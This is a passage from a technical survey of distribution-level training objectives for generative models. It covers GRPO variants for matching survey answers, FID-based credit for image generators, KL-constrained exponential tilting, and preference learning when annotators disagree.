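Gao and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen3.5-9B. The prompt asked the model to answer a GlobalOpinionQA question as a randomly selected adult from a given country. Unlike the prompts in *Sample What You Say*, it did not state the distribution of answers, which was used only in the reward during training. The table shows the average squared distance to the human distribution after 200 training steps, measured on 510 questions the model had not seen. Before training, the distance was 0.197.

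| | 2 samples | 4 samples | 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.491 | 0.181 | 0.179 |
| Witness advantage, mean subtracted | same as GRPO | 0.096 | 0.073 |
| Team-GRPO | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.077 |

With two samples, GRPO made the model much worse, as the researchers had predicted before running the experiment. On about 97% of the test items, at least 90% of its answers were the same. REINFORCE reached 0.131, between GRPO and Team-GRPO, also as predicted. With eight samples, the witness advantage and Team-GRPO performed equally well, because the remaining bias is smaller than the differences between training runs.

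These results are strong evidence against using group-dependent rewards with GRPO in pairs. They are weaker evidence on whether numerical credits are the best way to learn a population's answers, since every method compared used them. Even the successful models still differed noticeably from the survey data. With Team-GRPO and two samples, the total variation error fell from 0.33 to 0.24.

### Where the method needs a list of answers

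The witness advantage depends on counting repeated outcomes. Two long answers almost never match word for word, so the leave-one-out frequency would be zero for nearly every output, and the credit would no longer reflect the model's repetition of the same idea in different words. *Sample What You Say* suggests measuring similarity between free-form answers as a next step, but its experiments cover only outcomes that a program can list. The most complex were pairs of siblings chosen from a family of up to 20 children. For a family of eight children, which has 28 valid pairs, training reduced excess TV from 0.568 to 0.358.

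Long lists are also difficult. Poisson targets still had an excess TV of 0.421 after training, because the model put too much probability on numbers the target almost never produces. Both papers also used models that are small by current standards, so neither shows whether a much larger model would have as much of the problem or the same side effects from training.

Team-GRPO doesn't need a list of outcomes if the reward can compare outputs another way. Gao and colleagues trained the 9B model on open-ended requests with the quality-times-distance reward, then tested it on NoveltyBench, which counts how many meaningfully different answers a model gives in ten attempts. With two samples per prompt, GRPO reduced the average from 4.33 to 2.65, while Team-GRPO raised it slightly to 4.56. GRPO's individual answers were better, with the first answer averaging 9.04 for quality, compared with 8.51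 for Team-GRPO.

That reward has no target proportions, so answers need only be good and different from one another to score highly. Matching a particular distribution with the witness advantage requires $q(x)$ for every outcome that can appear in training. A survey provides these probabilities as percentages, but a music collection provides only examples of what the model should produce, without a probability for each possible clip.

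## Numerical credit when the target is known only from samples

A collection of photographs doesn't assign probabilities to pictures, so the witness advantage can't use it as a target. Researchers instead compare the features of generated and real images, usually with the Fréchet distance. The standard version, FID-50K, uses 50,000 generated images. Smaller samples give worse scores for the same model. One generator scores below 9 with 50,000 images and about 14.5 with 5,000.

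A single score for 50,000 images is too little feedback to train on. Researchers have assigned credit to individual images or small subsets by replacing a few images in a large set, leaving one image out, or differentiating the score. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024) was an early paper to use a distribution-based reward for image models. Also in 2024, *Training Diffusion Models Towards Diverse Image Generation with Reinforcement Learning* rewarded each image based on how much its removal changed the maximum mean discrepancy to a curated set of images.

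### Replacing 50 images in 5,000

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards*, fine-tuned SiT-XL/2, which turns random noise into a picture of a requested class from ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Their method, subset replacement, works as follows:

1. The model generates a pool of 5,000 images, balanced across the classes.
2. It generates 50 new images, which take the places of 50 randomly chosen pool images of the same classes.
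3. The trainer computes the FID between the altered pool and 5,000 real images.
4. Each of the 50 new images receives the negative of that FID as its reward.
5. The trainer does the same with other subsets, always starting from the original pool, and turns the rewards into advantages by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation.
6. After ten training steps, the current model generates a new pool.

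The shared reward doesn't vanish, because the trainer compares subsets. The pool removes most of the sampling error that makes the scores of small groups noisy. The 50 new images score well if they supply what the other 4,950 lack.

The coin example shows why the pool needs refreshing. Suppose the pool holds 4,500 heads and 500 tails, and the target is 70% heads. Adding 50 new tosses that are all tails only lowers the pool to about 89% heads, so more tails always improves the score. This stays true even after the model has fallen below 70% heads, if the pool has not been refreshed. A pool that never changed would therefore have the same fault as a fixed label. Li and colleagues tried refreshing every 5, 10 and 20 steps, and 10 gave the best final FID.

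After 450 training steps, FID-50K fell from 8.30 to 5.77, and FD-DINOv2, the same distance computed with features from a different image network, fell from 230.39 to 164.88. A simpler variant, which only imitated the best-scoring subsets, reached an FID-50K of 6.98 and an FD-DINOv2 of 183.75. When the researchers instead trained the same model on ImageReward, which predicts how much people will like a single image, FID rose to 34.26. The pictures also began to look alike and developed odd rainbow patterns.

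The best run took about 20 hours on 16 Nvidia Hopper GPUs, or 320 GPU-hours. Using a set score accounted for little of that time. In a separate timing test, computing FID took 8% of each step and regenerating the pool added about 4.6%, while updating the model took 71.5%.

The effect of pool size is less clear. Results generally improved as the pool grew from 2,500 to 10,000 images, but a pool of 7,500 did worse than the smaller ones. Li and colleagues argue that small pools represent the model poorly and that in very large ones the new images hardly affect the score. Neither effect would explain a dip only at 7,500, so the dip may be variation between runs. Li and colleagues chose a pool of 5,000. Replacing 50 images worked better than replacing 100 or 200.

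The gain depends on how the model generates its images. Training needs random noise at every denoising step so that the model can try different outputs, but many users run a faster sampler that adds no noise after the start. With that sampler, FID barely improved. The 5.77 is also the best FID of the run, and fifty steps later FID was back up to 6.04.

To avoid the random steps, the researchers also used the reward to train a small network that chooses the weights for averaging eight saved versions of an image model, EDM2, into one model. FID fell from 3.74 to 3.52 for the extra-small EDM2 and from 2.57 to 2.52 for the small one. These gains are modest, but every image in a set comes from the same choice of weights, so the set's score can be credited to that choice without being divided among the images.

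### Leaving one image out

In subset replacement, a poor image gets the same credit as the 49 others in its subset. Baran, Kandemir and Cinbis (2026), in *Policy-based Tuning of Autoregressive Image Models with Instance- and Distribution-Level Rewards*, give each image its own. They work with autoregressive image models, which build a picture token by token as a language model builds a sentence. The credit for image $j$ is

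$$r_j=\mathrm{FID}(\text{all images except }j)-\mathrm{FID}(\text{all images}),$$

which is positive if the distance gets worse without the image. This is the idea behind Team-GRPO, applied to a distance from real images.

If a single feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the real collection, and the model produces four images with the values $-1,-1,-1$ and $+1$, their Fréchet distance from the collection is 0.27. Removing the $+1$ image raises the distance to 2, so that image's credit is $+1.73$. Removing one of the others lowers it to 0.11, so the credit for each of those is $-0.15$.

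Real images have 2,048 features in this calculation, and a training batch has only 144 images. Two simplifications make the method workable. The first is to compare only the mean and standard deviation of each feature, ignoring correlations between features. The second is to keep running statistics. After each batch, the trainer updates the mean $\mu$ and the mean square $m$ of every feature:

$$\mu\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,\mu+\alpha\,\mu_{\text{batch}},\qquad m\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,m+\alpha\,m_{\text{batch}}$$

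An image's credit is then the difference between this update computed with the image in the batch and without it. Baran and colleagues use $\alpha=0.5$, so if the model hardly changes between batches, the running mean is only about as precise as one from three batches, or 430 images. Running statistics still helped when they used all their rewards, lowering FID for the LlamaGen-L model from 4.64 to 3.83, compared with 4.06 using the batch alone.

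The full method adds two rewards for single images: CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches its class name, and HPSv2, which predicts human preference. The table shows the effects separately. Inception Score, a common quality measure, rises when a classifier recognises each image confidently and the classes are evenly represented.

| Reward for LlamaGen-L | FID (lower is better) | Inception Score (higher is better) |
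|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.64 | 196.8 |
| Leave-one-out FID | 3.97 | 188.1 |
| CLIPScore and HPSv2 | 6.21 | 220.3 |
| All three | 3.83 | 215.9 |

So leave-one-out credit can improve a set score by itself. It can also offset the damage that single-image rewards do to that score, but for this it relied on a KL penalty and a bonus for varied tokens. When the researchers kept all three rewards and removed the KL penalty, FID rose to 10.14, more than twice the original model's. Removing the bonus instead raised FID to 4.96. With leave-one-out FID as the only reward, the KL penalty made no useful difference.

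The improvement was largest without classifier-free guidance, a common technique that sharpens images by running the model twice for each token. Without guidance, FID fell from 10.24 to 5.12 for LlamaGen-L and from 12.66 to 4.55 for the larger LlamaGen-XL. Training took 10 to 14 hours on four A100 GPUs. The leave-one-out calculation took 0.03 seconds of an iteration that lasted almost a minute.

### Differentiating the score

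A third option is to work out the first variation on paper and evaluate it for each image. Passaro and colleagues do this for several set scores. For the negative of a squared maximum mean discrepancy, the credit is

$$r_{\mathrm{MMD}}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\pi}[\rho(x,x')]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[\rho(x,y)],$$

where $\pi$ is the model, $q$ the target and $\rho(x,y)$ the distance between two images raised to a power between 0 and 2. An image gains by being far from the model's other images and loses by being far from the target's.

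To use this formula, the trainer only has to average distances to examples, and doesn't need the probability of an image under the target. For the coin, let the distance be 1 between heads and tails and 0 between matching tosses. If 70% of the example tosses are heads, a head gets credit $(1-p)-0.3=0.7-p$ and a tail gets $p-0.7$. This is half the witness advantage, which needed the target probabilities as input.

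For the negative of the Fréchet distance, let $f$ be the image's feature vector. Then

$$r_{\mathrm{FD}}(x)=-\left[2(\mu_\pi-\mu_q)^\top f+(f-\mu_\pi)^\top M\,(f-\mu_\pi)\right],$$

$$M=I-\Sigma_q^{1/2}\left(\Sigma_q^{1/2}\,\Sigma_\pi\,\Sigma_q^{1/2}\right)^{-1/2}\Sigma_q^{1/2}.$$

The first term corrects the mean and the second corrects the spread. With one feature, $M$ is $1-\sigma_q/\sigma_\pi$. Suppose both means are zero. If the model's standard deviation is half the target's, $M=-1$ and the credit is $f^2$, so images farthest from the mean get the most credit. If the model's standard deviation is twice the target's, the credit is $-f^2/2$, so those images get the least. When the mean and the spread both match, every image gets zero credit.

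Passaro and colleagues use these credits to limit damage from another reward, so their target is the pretrained model's own distribution rather than a collection of photographs. The credits compare finished images, whereas the usual KL penalty for diffusion models compares the denoising steps of the trained and pretrained models. The researchers add the credits to the advantages in RAM, a fast method for training diffusion models on rewards.

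They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval, which checks whether a picture contains the requested objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. Because a model usually drifts further as its reward rises, they compared models at the point where each first reached the same GenEval score. The table shows the results at a score of 0.96. Only one setting of RAM's ordinary penalty reached that score in all three runs. They measured drift as the Fréchet distance between the fine-tuned model's images and the pretrained model's images for the same prompt. The values are far above normal FID because each comparison uses only 64 images per model.

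| | Drift (lower is better) | Diversity (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RAM with ordinary penalty | 119.9 | 0.174 |
| With MMD credit | 110.8 | 0.196 |
| With Fréchet credit | 112.0 | 0.193 |
| With diversity credit | 114.5 | 0.225 |

The credit in the last row rewards images only for differing from the model's other images for the same prompt, and it raised diversity the most. The two credits with a target reduced drift the most. None of these credits came close to restoring the pretrained model's diversity of 0.302. On a second task, drawing legible text, the Fréchet credit cut drift to 121.5, compared with 136.8 for the best ordinary penalty that reached the same score.

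Flow Density Control, the method of De Santi and colleagues, recomputes the first variation in each round and gives the training algorithm its gradient with respect to the image, rather than one number per image. The gradient shows how to change the image to earn more credit. For entropy, it is $-\nabla_x\log\pi(x)$. A diffusion model already estimates this gradient to remove noise, so the method never has to compute the probability of an image. If the score is concave and every calculation is exact, the gap to the best possible score shrinks in proportion to one over the number of rounds.

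Their main experiments have no collection to match, but they show that the approach can also be used with rewards that aren't distances. In one, the researchers trained a molecule generator to produce a few molecules with very low energy, scoring only the best 0.2% of its output. Those molecules averaged 41.8 on the energy reward, compared with 39.7 for a standard method that maximises the average, but the average over all molecules was lower (27.5 compared with 29.1). In another, two rounds of entropy maximisation with Stable Diffusion 1.4 gave more varied pictures for the prompt "A creative bridge design", as measured by the Vendi score on 100 images.

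### Noise, cost and what the score must allow

All three kinds of credit estimate the same quantity. Passaro and colleagues show that leave-one-out credit for the Fréchet distance equals the first variation divided by the number of other images, plus a constant, with an error that shrinks quickly as the set grows. In the four-image example, the gap in leave-one-out credit between the $+1$ image and the others is 1.89, while the gap calculated from the first variation is 0.77. With 400 images in the same proportions, the two agree to within half a percent. The credit for replacing an image is the first variation of the new image minus that of the old one, divided by the size of the set. Subset replacement adds up 50 such differences.

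| | Noise in one image's credit | Measured cost | What the score must allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subset replacement | High, since 50 images share one reward | About 13% of step time | Any set can be scored |
| Leaving one out | Lower, mostly from the running statistics | Under 0.1% of step time, in the simplified form | Cheap rescoring without one image |
| First variation | Lower, but small errors can grow for the Fréchet distance | 3–9% more time per step | A formula for the derivative |

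The reward from subset replacement is noisier than the small variation in FID suggests. Li and colleagues report that FID varies by only 0.14% or 0.28% within a training step (the paper gives both figures) and conclude that the reward is stable. But the subsets share 99% of their images, so the differences between good and bad subsets are also tiny. If the 50 new images have independent and equally variable effects, each accounts for 2% of the variation that the new images cause. Training has to average over many subsets to find out which kinds of image help.

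In return, subset replacement requires the least of the score. Like DRAGON's swaps, it needs only a number for each set, which could come from a program or a judge. Leaving one out also works without a derivative, but it needs a new score for every image, and the effect of one image is hard to detect if the score is coarse or random. It is fast for FID only because the simplified calculation ignores correlations between features. When Baran and colleagues included them, the calculation took 18 times as long, even after they had compressed the 2,048 features to 128.

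Using the first variation avoids rescoring but requires a new derivation for each score. For the Fréchet distance, it contains an inverse matrix, which magnifies errors in directions where the features hardly vary. Passaro and colleagues controlled this by adjusting the covariances and keeping a longer running average. The formula for the maximum mean discrepancy has no such inverse, and they estimated it from 24 generated and 8 reference images per prompt. The score need not be differentiable with respect to the image's pixels, although Flow Density Control requires it to be.

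None of these papers compares the three kinds of credit on the same model and score. The FID improvements come from different generators, so they are weak evidence of which credit is best.

### Scores the models did not train on

These results use the same score for training and testing, so a model could learn to score well on the feature network behind FID without making better or more varied pictures. DRAGON's music models give reason to worry about this, since training on one encoder's distance often made another encoder's distance much worse.

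The image models didn't show that pattern. FD-DINOv2, which uses a separately trained network, fell by 28.5% in Li and colleagues' experiment, almost as much as FID. They also report large improvements in two other distances, but both use the same features as FID and so add little evidence. Precision, the share of generated images that lie close to real ones, rose from 0.698 to 0.729, so the pictures became more realistic. The evidence on variety is mixed. Recall, the share of real images that lie close to generated ones, fell from 0.753 to 0.726, but a related measure, coverage, rose from 0.870 to 0.895.

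Baran and colleagues found a similar pattern for their smallest model, where precision rose from 0.74 to 0.82 and recall fell from 0.61 to 0.54. For LlamaGen-L, recall and two measures of how much images of the same class differ didn't change. The Fréchet distance in the feature space of CLIP, a network that links images and text, fell from 4.16 to 3.80. This drop is weaker evidence than it seems because the training reward included CLIPScore.

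In their experiments, Passaro and colleagues computed the credit based on maximum mean discrepancy using only the image model's own compressed representation, with no outside feature network. Its improvements in drift and diversity therefore can't come from fitting the network used to measure them.

Baran and colleagues collected human judgements for one of the models, LlamaGen-L. They showed people pairs of images, one from the original model and one from the version trained with all three rewards. Participants chose the more realistic image, or the one that better matched five real photographs.

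| | Preferred trained model | Tie | Preferred original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism, with guidance | 117 | 41 | 102 |
| Match to photographs, with guidance | 135 | 31 | 94 |
| Realism, without guidance | 318 | 103 | 149 |
| Match to photographs, without guidance | 291 | 96 | 183 |

The realism result with guidance could easily be due to chance ($p=0.34$), but the other three are statistically significant. The study can't show how much of the preference is due to the leave-one-out reward, because the same model also trained on a predictor of human preference. Participants judged one image from each model at a time, so they couldn't notice if a model kept producing similar pictures.

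Automatic preference scores also fail to detect a loss of diversity. In one of Passaro and colleagues' runs without distributional credit, the average ImageReward score rose from 0.84 to 1.12 within 30 training steps, while diversity fell from 0.302 to 0.179.

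## The case for fitting the target distribution directly

Sometimes the trainer already knows what the distribution should look like. For example, a coin should land heads 70% of the time, or half the lawyers in a collection of stories should be women. *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints* (Smith, Diamant and Trippe, 2025) writes such a goal as a constraint and trains the model to meet it. Nobody has to label outputs or design a reward for them.

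### The closest model that meets the constraint

The designer chooses a function $h(y)$ that measures something about an output, and a value $h^*$ that its average should have. For the coin, $h$ is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and $h^*=0.7$. Many different models can meet a constraint, so Smith and colleagues look for the one that changes least:

$$\min_\pi\;\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[h(y)]=h^*$$

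If the model can represent any distribution, and $h^*$ lies strictly inside the range of possible averages, the solution is an *exponential tilt* of the reference model:

$$\pi_\alpha(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp(\alpha\,h(y))$$

Here $\alpha$ is the constraint's multiplier. With several constraints, each has its own multiplier and the terms add up in the exponent. Two outputs with the same $h$ keep their relative probabilities, because changing that ratio would increase the KL divergence without changing the average of $h$.

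For the coin that lands heads 90% of the time, the tilt has to satisfy

$$\frac{0.9\,e^\alpha}{0.9\,e^\alpha+0.1}=0.7,\qquad\text{so}\qquad e^\alpha=\frac{7}{27}\quad\text{and}\quad\alpha\approx-1.35.$$

The tilt multiplies the probability of heads by 0.26 and leaves the probability of tails unchanged. That gives 0.233 for heads and 0.1 for tails, which rescale to 70% and 30%.

A language model has too many possible outputs for this calculation, so Smith and colleagues estimate the multiplier from $N$ samples of the original model:

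$$\hat\alpha=\arg\max_\alpha\left[\alpha h^*-\log\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N\exp(\alpha\,h(y_n))\right]$$

At the maximum, the average of the samples, each weighted by $\exp(\alpha h)$, is exactly $h^*$. For example, with 900 heads and 100 tails, giving each head a weight of about 0.26 makes the heads count as about 233, so the weighted share of heads is 70%. The trainer therefore knows the multiplier before training starts.

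### A constraint turned into an ordinary reward

The tilt has the same form as the optimal model behind DPO, with $\beta\alpha h(y)$ as the reward. *A unified perspective on fine-tuning and sampling with diffusion and flow models* (2026) likewise treats reward fine-tuning as one case of exponential tilting. For the coin with $\beta=1$, the reward is $-1.35$ for heads and 0 for tails, and these values don't change during training.

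A fixed reward produces the right model only if it matches the first variation at the *final* model, which is normally unknown. Here the multiplier gives the missing difference between heads and tails, so a distributional constraint can be written as an ordinary reward.

The reward only works with a KL penalty of the matching strength. Without the penalty, the best model always outputs tails. With half the penalty, the best model for the same reward outputs heads 38% of the time.

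DPO could use this reward if its labels were graded. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) describes one suitable loss, conservative DPO, which replaces the label with a probability $\hat p$ that $a$ beats $b$. If $m$ is the implicit reward of $a$ minus that of $b$, the loss is

$$-\hat p\,\log\sigma(m)-(1-\hat p)\,\log\sigma(-m),$$

which is smallest when $\sigma(m)=\hat p$. To reach the tilt, the trainer sets

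$$\hat p=\sigma\big(\beta\alpha\,(h(a)-h(b))\big).$$

At $\beta=0.1$, tails should beat heads with probability 53.4%. This is the proportion that made DPO settle at 70% heads earlier, and it follows from the multiplier. Two outputs with the same $h$ get a label of 50%, which leaves their ratio unchanged. Errors in the label matter less when $\beta$ is larger. At $\beta=1$ the correct label is 79.4%, and setting it one percentage point too high gives 69% heads instead of 70%. The same mistake at $\beta=0.1$ gives 61%.

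The trainer can also skip the probabilities. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) uses a squared loss to fit differences in implicit reward to given differences in explicit reward, so the $-0.135$ difference between heads and tails could be the target.

Only some losses with graded labels would work. The geometric averaging in the first of these papers weakens the push as the label approaches 50% but never reverses it, so the coin would still drift to all tails. KTO has the same problem with mixed labels, and NPO has no label to grade. The conversion therefore works only for DPO, and only with a loss that has a minimum at the required ratio. Both suitable losses come from work on ordinary preferences, so the case for using them here rests on mathematics, not experiments.

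### CGM-reward and CGM-relax

Smith and colleagues train on fresh samples instead of pairs, with two alternative losses. CGM-reward first estimates the multiplier and then minimises the divergence from the tilted model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}}=\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\hat\alpha})=\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[\hat\alpha\,h(y)]+\text{constant}$$

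This is the RLHF objective with $\beta=1$ and a reward of $\hat\alpha h(y)$.

CGM-relax needs no multiplier. It replaces the constraint with a penalty for missing it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{relax}}=\big\|\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[h(y)]-h^*\big\|^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

A smaller $\lambda$ brings the average closer to its target but lets the model move further from the original. The coin would settle at 73% heads with $\lambda=0.05$ and at 70.3% with $\lambda=0.005$. CGM-relax subtracts the sampling noise from its batch estimate of the squared error. On average, a correct model therefore avoids the penalty for randomness in its samples that was one of the faults of the shared group score in *Sample What You Say*.

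Fitting the target directly is similar to using numerical credit. Apart from the KL term, the gradient of CGM-relax gives every output a credit of $2(h^*-\mathbb{E}[h])\,h(y)$, recalculated as the model changes. For the coin, this credit favours tails when the model produces more than 70% heads and heads when it produces fewer, as the witness advantage does. The constraint saves the work of designing this credit, because the credit follows from the stated goal.

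### From biographies to proteins

The idea is older than DPO. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, distinguished *pointwise* constraints, which every output must meet, from *distributional* ones, such as requiring that half of all texts mention a woman. They derived the same tilted target and estimated its multipliers from samples in much the same way. To train the model, they generated texts, weighted each one by its probability under the target divided by its probability under the model that generated it, and trained the model to imitate the weighted texts. Whenever the trained model came closer to the target than the model generating the texts, they used the trained model to generate the next ones.

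One test of this approach used a GPT-2 model that wrote biographies, 7.4% of them about women. With a target of 50%, training raised the share to about 36%. Another run set four targets at once. Sports and business biographies each had a target of 10%. Sports fell from 19.5% to 11.9%, and business from 10.9% to 10.2%. Science biographies rose from 1.5% to about 20%, half of their 40% target.

One of their comparisons shows why matching a target distribution differs from maximising probability under it. They used the unnormalised probability from their target for "very positive" text as the reward in ordinary reinforcement learning. All 10,000 outputs they sampled from the trained model were the same sentence, thanking readers for supporting journalism.

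Smith and colleagues applied their losses to four larger problems. Genie2 and ESM3, which generate protein structures, both produce too few that are rich in beta strands, a common shape within proteins. TarFlow generates pictures of wild animals, and 36% of them show lions while under 7% show foxes or wolves. Gemma-2-9B-IT, a language model, wrote children's stories about people in eight professions, and only 18% of the lawyers in them were women.

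| Model | Goal | CGM-relax | CGM-reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genie2 | Structures distributed as in natural proteins | Distance cut almost fivefold (99 constraints) | Distance halved (15 constraints) |
| ESM3 | The same | Distance halved (99 constraints) | Distance cut 1.6-fold (15 constraints) |
| TarFlow | Six animals equally often | TV from 0.306 to 0.101 | No real improvement |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | Equal numbers of men and women in each profession | Imbalance cut by up to 94% | Slightly better than the 81% cut from Khalifa and colleagues' method |

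The protein results are the strongest evidence that the losses do more than add randomness. Raising Genie2's sampling noise also made its structures more varied, but 74% of them failed a test of physical plausibility, compared with 14% after CGM-relax. When ESM3's temperature was raised, 97% of its structures failed.

The animal pictures got worse in some ways. FID, measured against photographs reweighted to the same balance of animals, rose from 15.9 to 21.0. About 8% of the pictures no longer showed any of the six animals, and others blended several. In the best run, foxes rose from 2.6% to 15.7%, close to the target of 16.7%, but tigers fell from 12.6% to 8.5%. Training and testing used the same image classifier, so the test can't reveal the classifier's errors.

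Asking in the prompt for male and female characters with equal probability reduced the imbalance in the stories but left much of it. CGM-relax removed most of the rest, but it moved further from the original model than the other two methods did. Of six professions not included in the training, four became more balanced and two became less balanced.

Even when the target is known exactly, training may not reach it. *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (2026) compared a model trained by another method with the exact tilt of its starting distribution. For moderate tilts, training moved the relevant properties only 50% to 54% as far as the exact tilt would have.

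### Targets inferred from choices or built from rewards

Some work describes preference training itself as learning a distribution. *Beyond RLHF* (2025), whose first version had the title *Alignment as Distribution Learning*, assumes that an ideal model $\pi^*$ exists and that people's choices reveal its probabilities:

$$\frac{\text{chance that people choose }a}{\text{chance that people choose }b}=\left(\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}\right)^{\gamma}$$

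If $\gamma=1$ and the ideal coin lands heads 70% of the time, people choose heads over tails in 70% of comparisons. Fitting the formula to those choices recovers the 70% coin from any starting model. DPO at $\beta=1$ would instead use the same choices to correct its reference model, raising the probability of heads from the reference's 90% to about 95%.

The paper derives three objectives from this assumption. The first fits the choices directly, with a separate KL penalty. The second, preference distillation, learns a reward model and replaces each hard label with the predicted probability of that choice. The third resembles RLHF with an added entropy term. The paper proves for all three that the KL divergence from the ideal model shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of comparisons, under assumptions about the model and the coverage of the data.

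These guarantees depend on what the choices mean. An annotator who prefers the better of two answers isn't reporting how often a model should give each one. The guarantees also depend on the exponent $\gamma$, which in practice the trainer picks. If people choose heads 70% of the time and the trainer assumes $\gamma=0.5$, the fitted coin lands heads about 84% of the time. The main experiments test answer quality, not whether the answers' frequencies match a known target. On a summarisation task with a 6.9-billion-parameter model, the first objective won 59.0% of comparisons with human-written summaries and DPO won 55.6%.

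Zhang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *DDO-RM*, also propose a "distribution-level" update, but theirs starts from a reward for each response. For a list of candidate responses, the method takes the current model's probabilities $p_i$ and the scores $r_i$ from a reward model, and builds the target

$$q_i\;\propto\;p_i\exp(\eta\,r_i/\tau),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size and $\tau$ a temperature. It then trains the model to match $q$. This is an exponential tilt too, and the paper shows that it maximises the average reward minus a KL penalty. However, the next target starts from the updated model, so with fixed scores the tilts accumulate and the highest-scoring candidate keeps gaining probability. Even the correct reward of $-1.35$ for heads would lead to a coin that always lands tails.

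In a test with a 410-million-parameter model and two candidates per prompt, DDO-RM ranked the preferred response first in 56.0% of held-out pairs, compared with 52.4% for DPO. Zhang, Zuo and colleagues call the results preliminary and note that DPO had no access to the reward model. The experiment used ordinary preferences, so it provides no evidence about rewards that score a whole distribution of outputs.

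### Goals that averages can't express, and rare outputs

The constraint approach works well for matching survey results, since each answer's share is an average. When a program can list every outcome with its probability, cross-entropy training on those probabilities is even simpler. A Fréchet distance of zero can in principle also be written as constraints on averages, because it requires only that means and covariances match. But with the usual 2,048 image features, this means about 2.1 million constraints, and Smith and colleagues tested at most 1,000. Entropy and the Vendi score can't be written this way, so a designer who wants more variety has to choose categories and set a share for each.

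*Fenchel Tilting* (2026) starts from a score of the whole distribution, which covers more goals than a list of averages, and looks for the best reweighting of the original model. But the paper notes that a model may be unable to represent a given reweighting.

Constraining the average of $h$ also controls only what $h$ measures. In the story experiment, $h$ was $-1$ for a male character, 1 for a female one and 0 when the program couldn't determine the gender, and the required average was 0. A model that wrote only characters of unclear gender would meet that constraint, and only the KL penalty discourages this.

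The multiplier has to be estimated from samples, which makes it imprecise for rare properties. For a yes-or-no property that the original model shows with probability $p$, the variance of the estimate from $N$ samples is about $1/(Np(1-p))$. A property that appears once in 1,000 outputs therefore needs 90 times as many samples as the 90% coin for the same precision. If the property never appears in the samples, no weighting can bring it to the required share, so the estimate doesn't exist.

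Smith and colleagues measured the effect in a simulation where the goal was to halve the probability of a rare outcome, using batches of 100 samples. Both losses, CGM-relax and CGM-reward, removed 80% to 90% of the error when the outcome had a probability of 1%, and about half of it at 0.1%. In a second test, they tried to raise the probability of a rare outcome to 80%, which worked for starting probabilities down to about 0.1%. Below that, CGM-relax succeeded only when enough examples of the outcome happened to appear during training, and CGM-reward left the model unchanged.

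Imposing many constraints at once creates a similar shortage. In another simulation, the model's outputs had independent features, each present half the time, and the goal was to raise every one to 80%. With more than 30 features, even 100,000 samples usually couldn't be reweighted to meet all the targets, so CGM-reward had no multipliers to use. CGM-relax still removed most of the error with 1,000 features, though it moved the model further than the ideal tilt would have.

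## When the population is people who disagree

A survey reports the share of people who gave each answer, but preference data records only which of two answers each annotator chose. These choices are per-instance labels, and each can accurately record someone's view. But if the model's answers should vary as the population's views do, the goal is still distributional, and the trainer has to recover the shares from the choices.

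### Seventy people prefer A

Suppose 100 people compare two answers to the same question, and 70 choose A while 30 choose B. The trainer pools the labels, so DPO trains on 70 pairs with A on top and 30 with B on top. As with the coin's mixed labels, the loss has a finite optimum:

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{70}{30}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prove in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* that RLHF has the same optimum. The table shows how often the trained model would give answer A.

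| Reference model's share of A | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=0.5$ | $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20.6% | 37.7% | 99.8% |
| 50% | 70% | 84.5% | 99.98% |
| 90% | 95.5% | 98% | 99.998% |

The trained model reliably matches the population's split only when $\beta=1$ and the reference model gives both answers equally often. Other combinations can reach 70% by coincidence, but at $\beta=0.1$ the reference model would have to give answer A about once in 2,050 attempts. According to Slocum and colleagues, $\beta$ is typically between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the ratio of people's preferences to the 10th power or higher.

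The information is not missing from the labels in this case, and a different pairwise loss can recover most of it. Slocum and colleagues' method, Soft Preference Learning, splits the KL penalty in two, with a coefficient $\beta$ for staying close to the reference model and another, $\alpha$, for keeping the answers spread out. The optimum becomes

$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\,p(y)^{1/\alpha},$$

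where $p(y)$ is the share of people who prefer $y$. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the three reference models in the table would end at 65%, 70% and 74%.

In their experiments, however, the method worked best with $\alpha$ between $\beta$ and 1, because quality fell when $\alpha$ was too high. They suggest that noise in the labels may be one reason. In HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human preferences about chatbot answers, annotators disagree 37% of the time, and much of this may be random error, in which case favouring the majority removes mistakes. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) likewise proposes that models match people's preferences only on prompts with no single correct answer.

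Label counts alone can't distinguish error from disagreement. If 100 people all slightly prefer A, and each would choose it 70% of the time, their pooled labels look the same as those from 70 people who always choose A and 30 who always choose B.

### The answers that annotators happened to compare

With three or more answers, the result also depends on which comparisons are in the dataset. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that with enough data, DPO's implicit reward ranks answers by a normalised Borda count:

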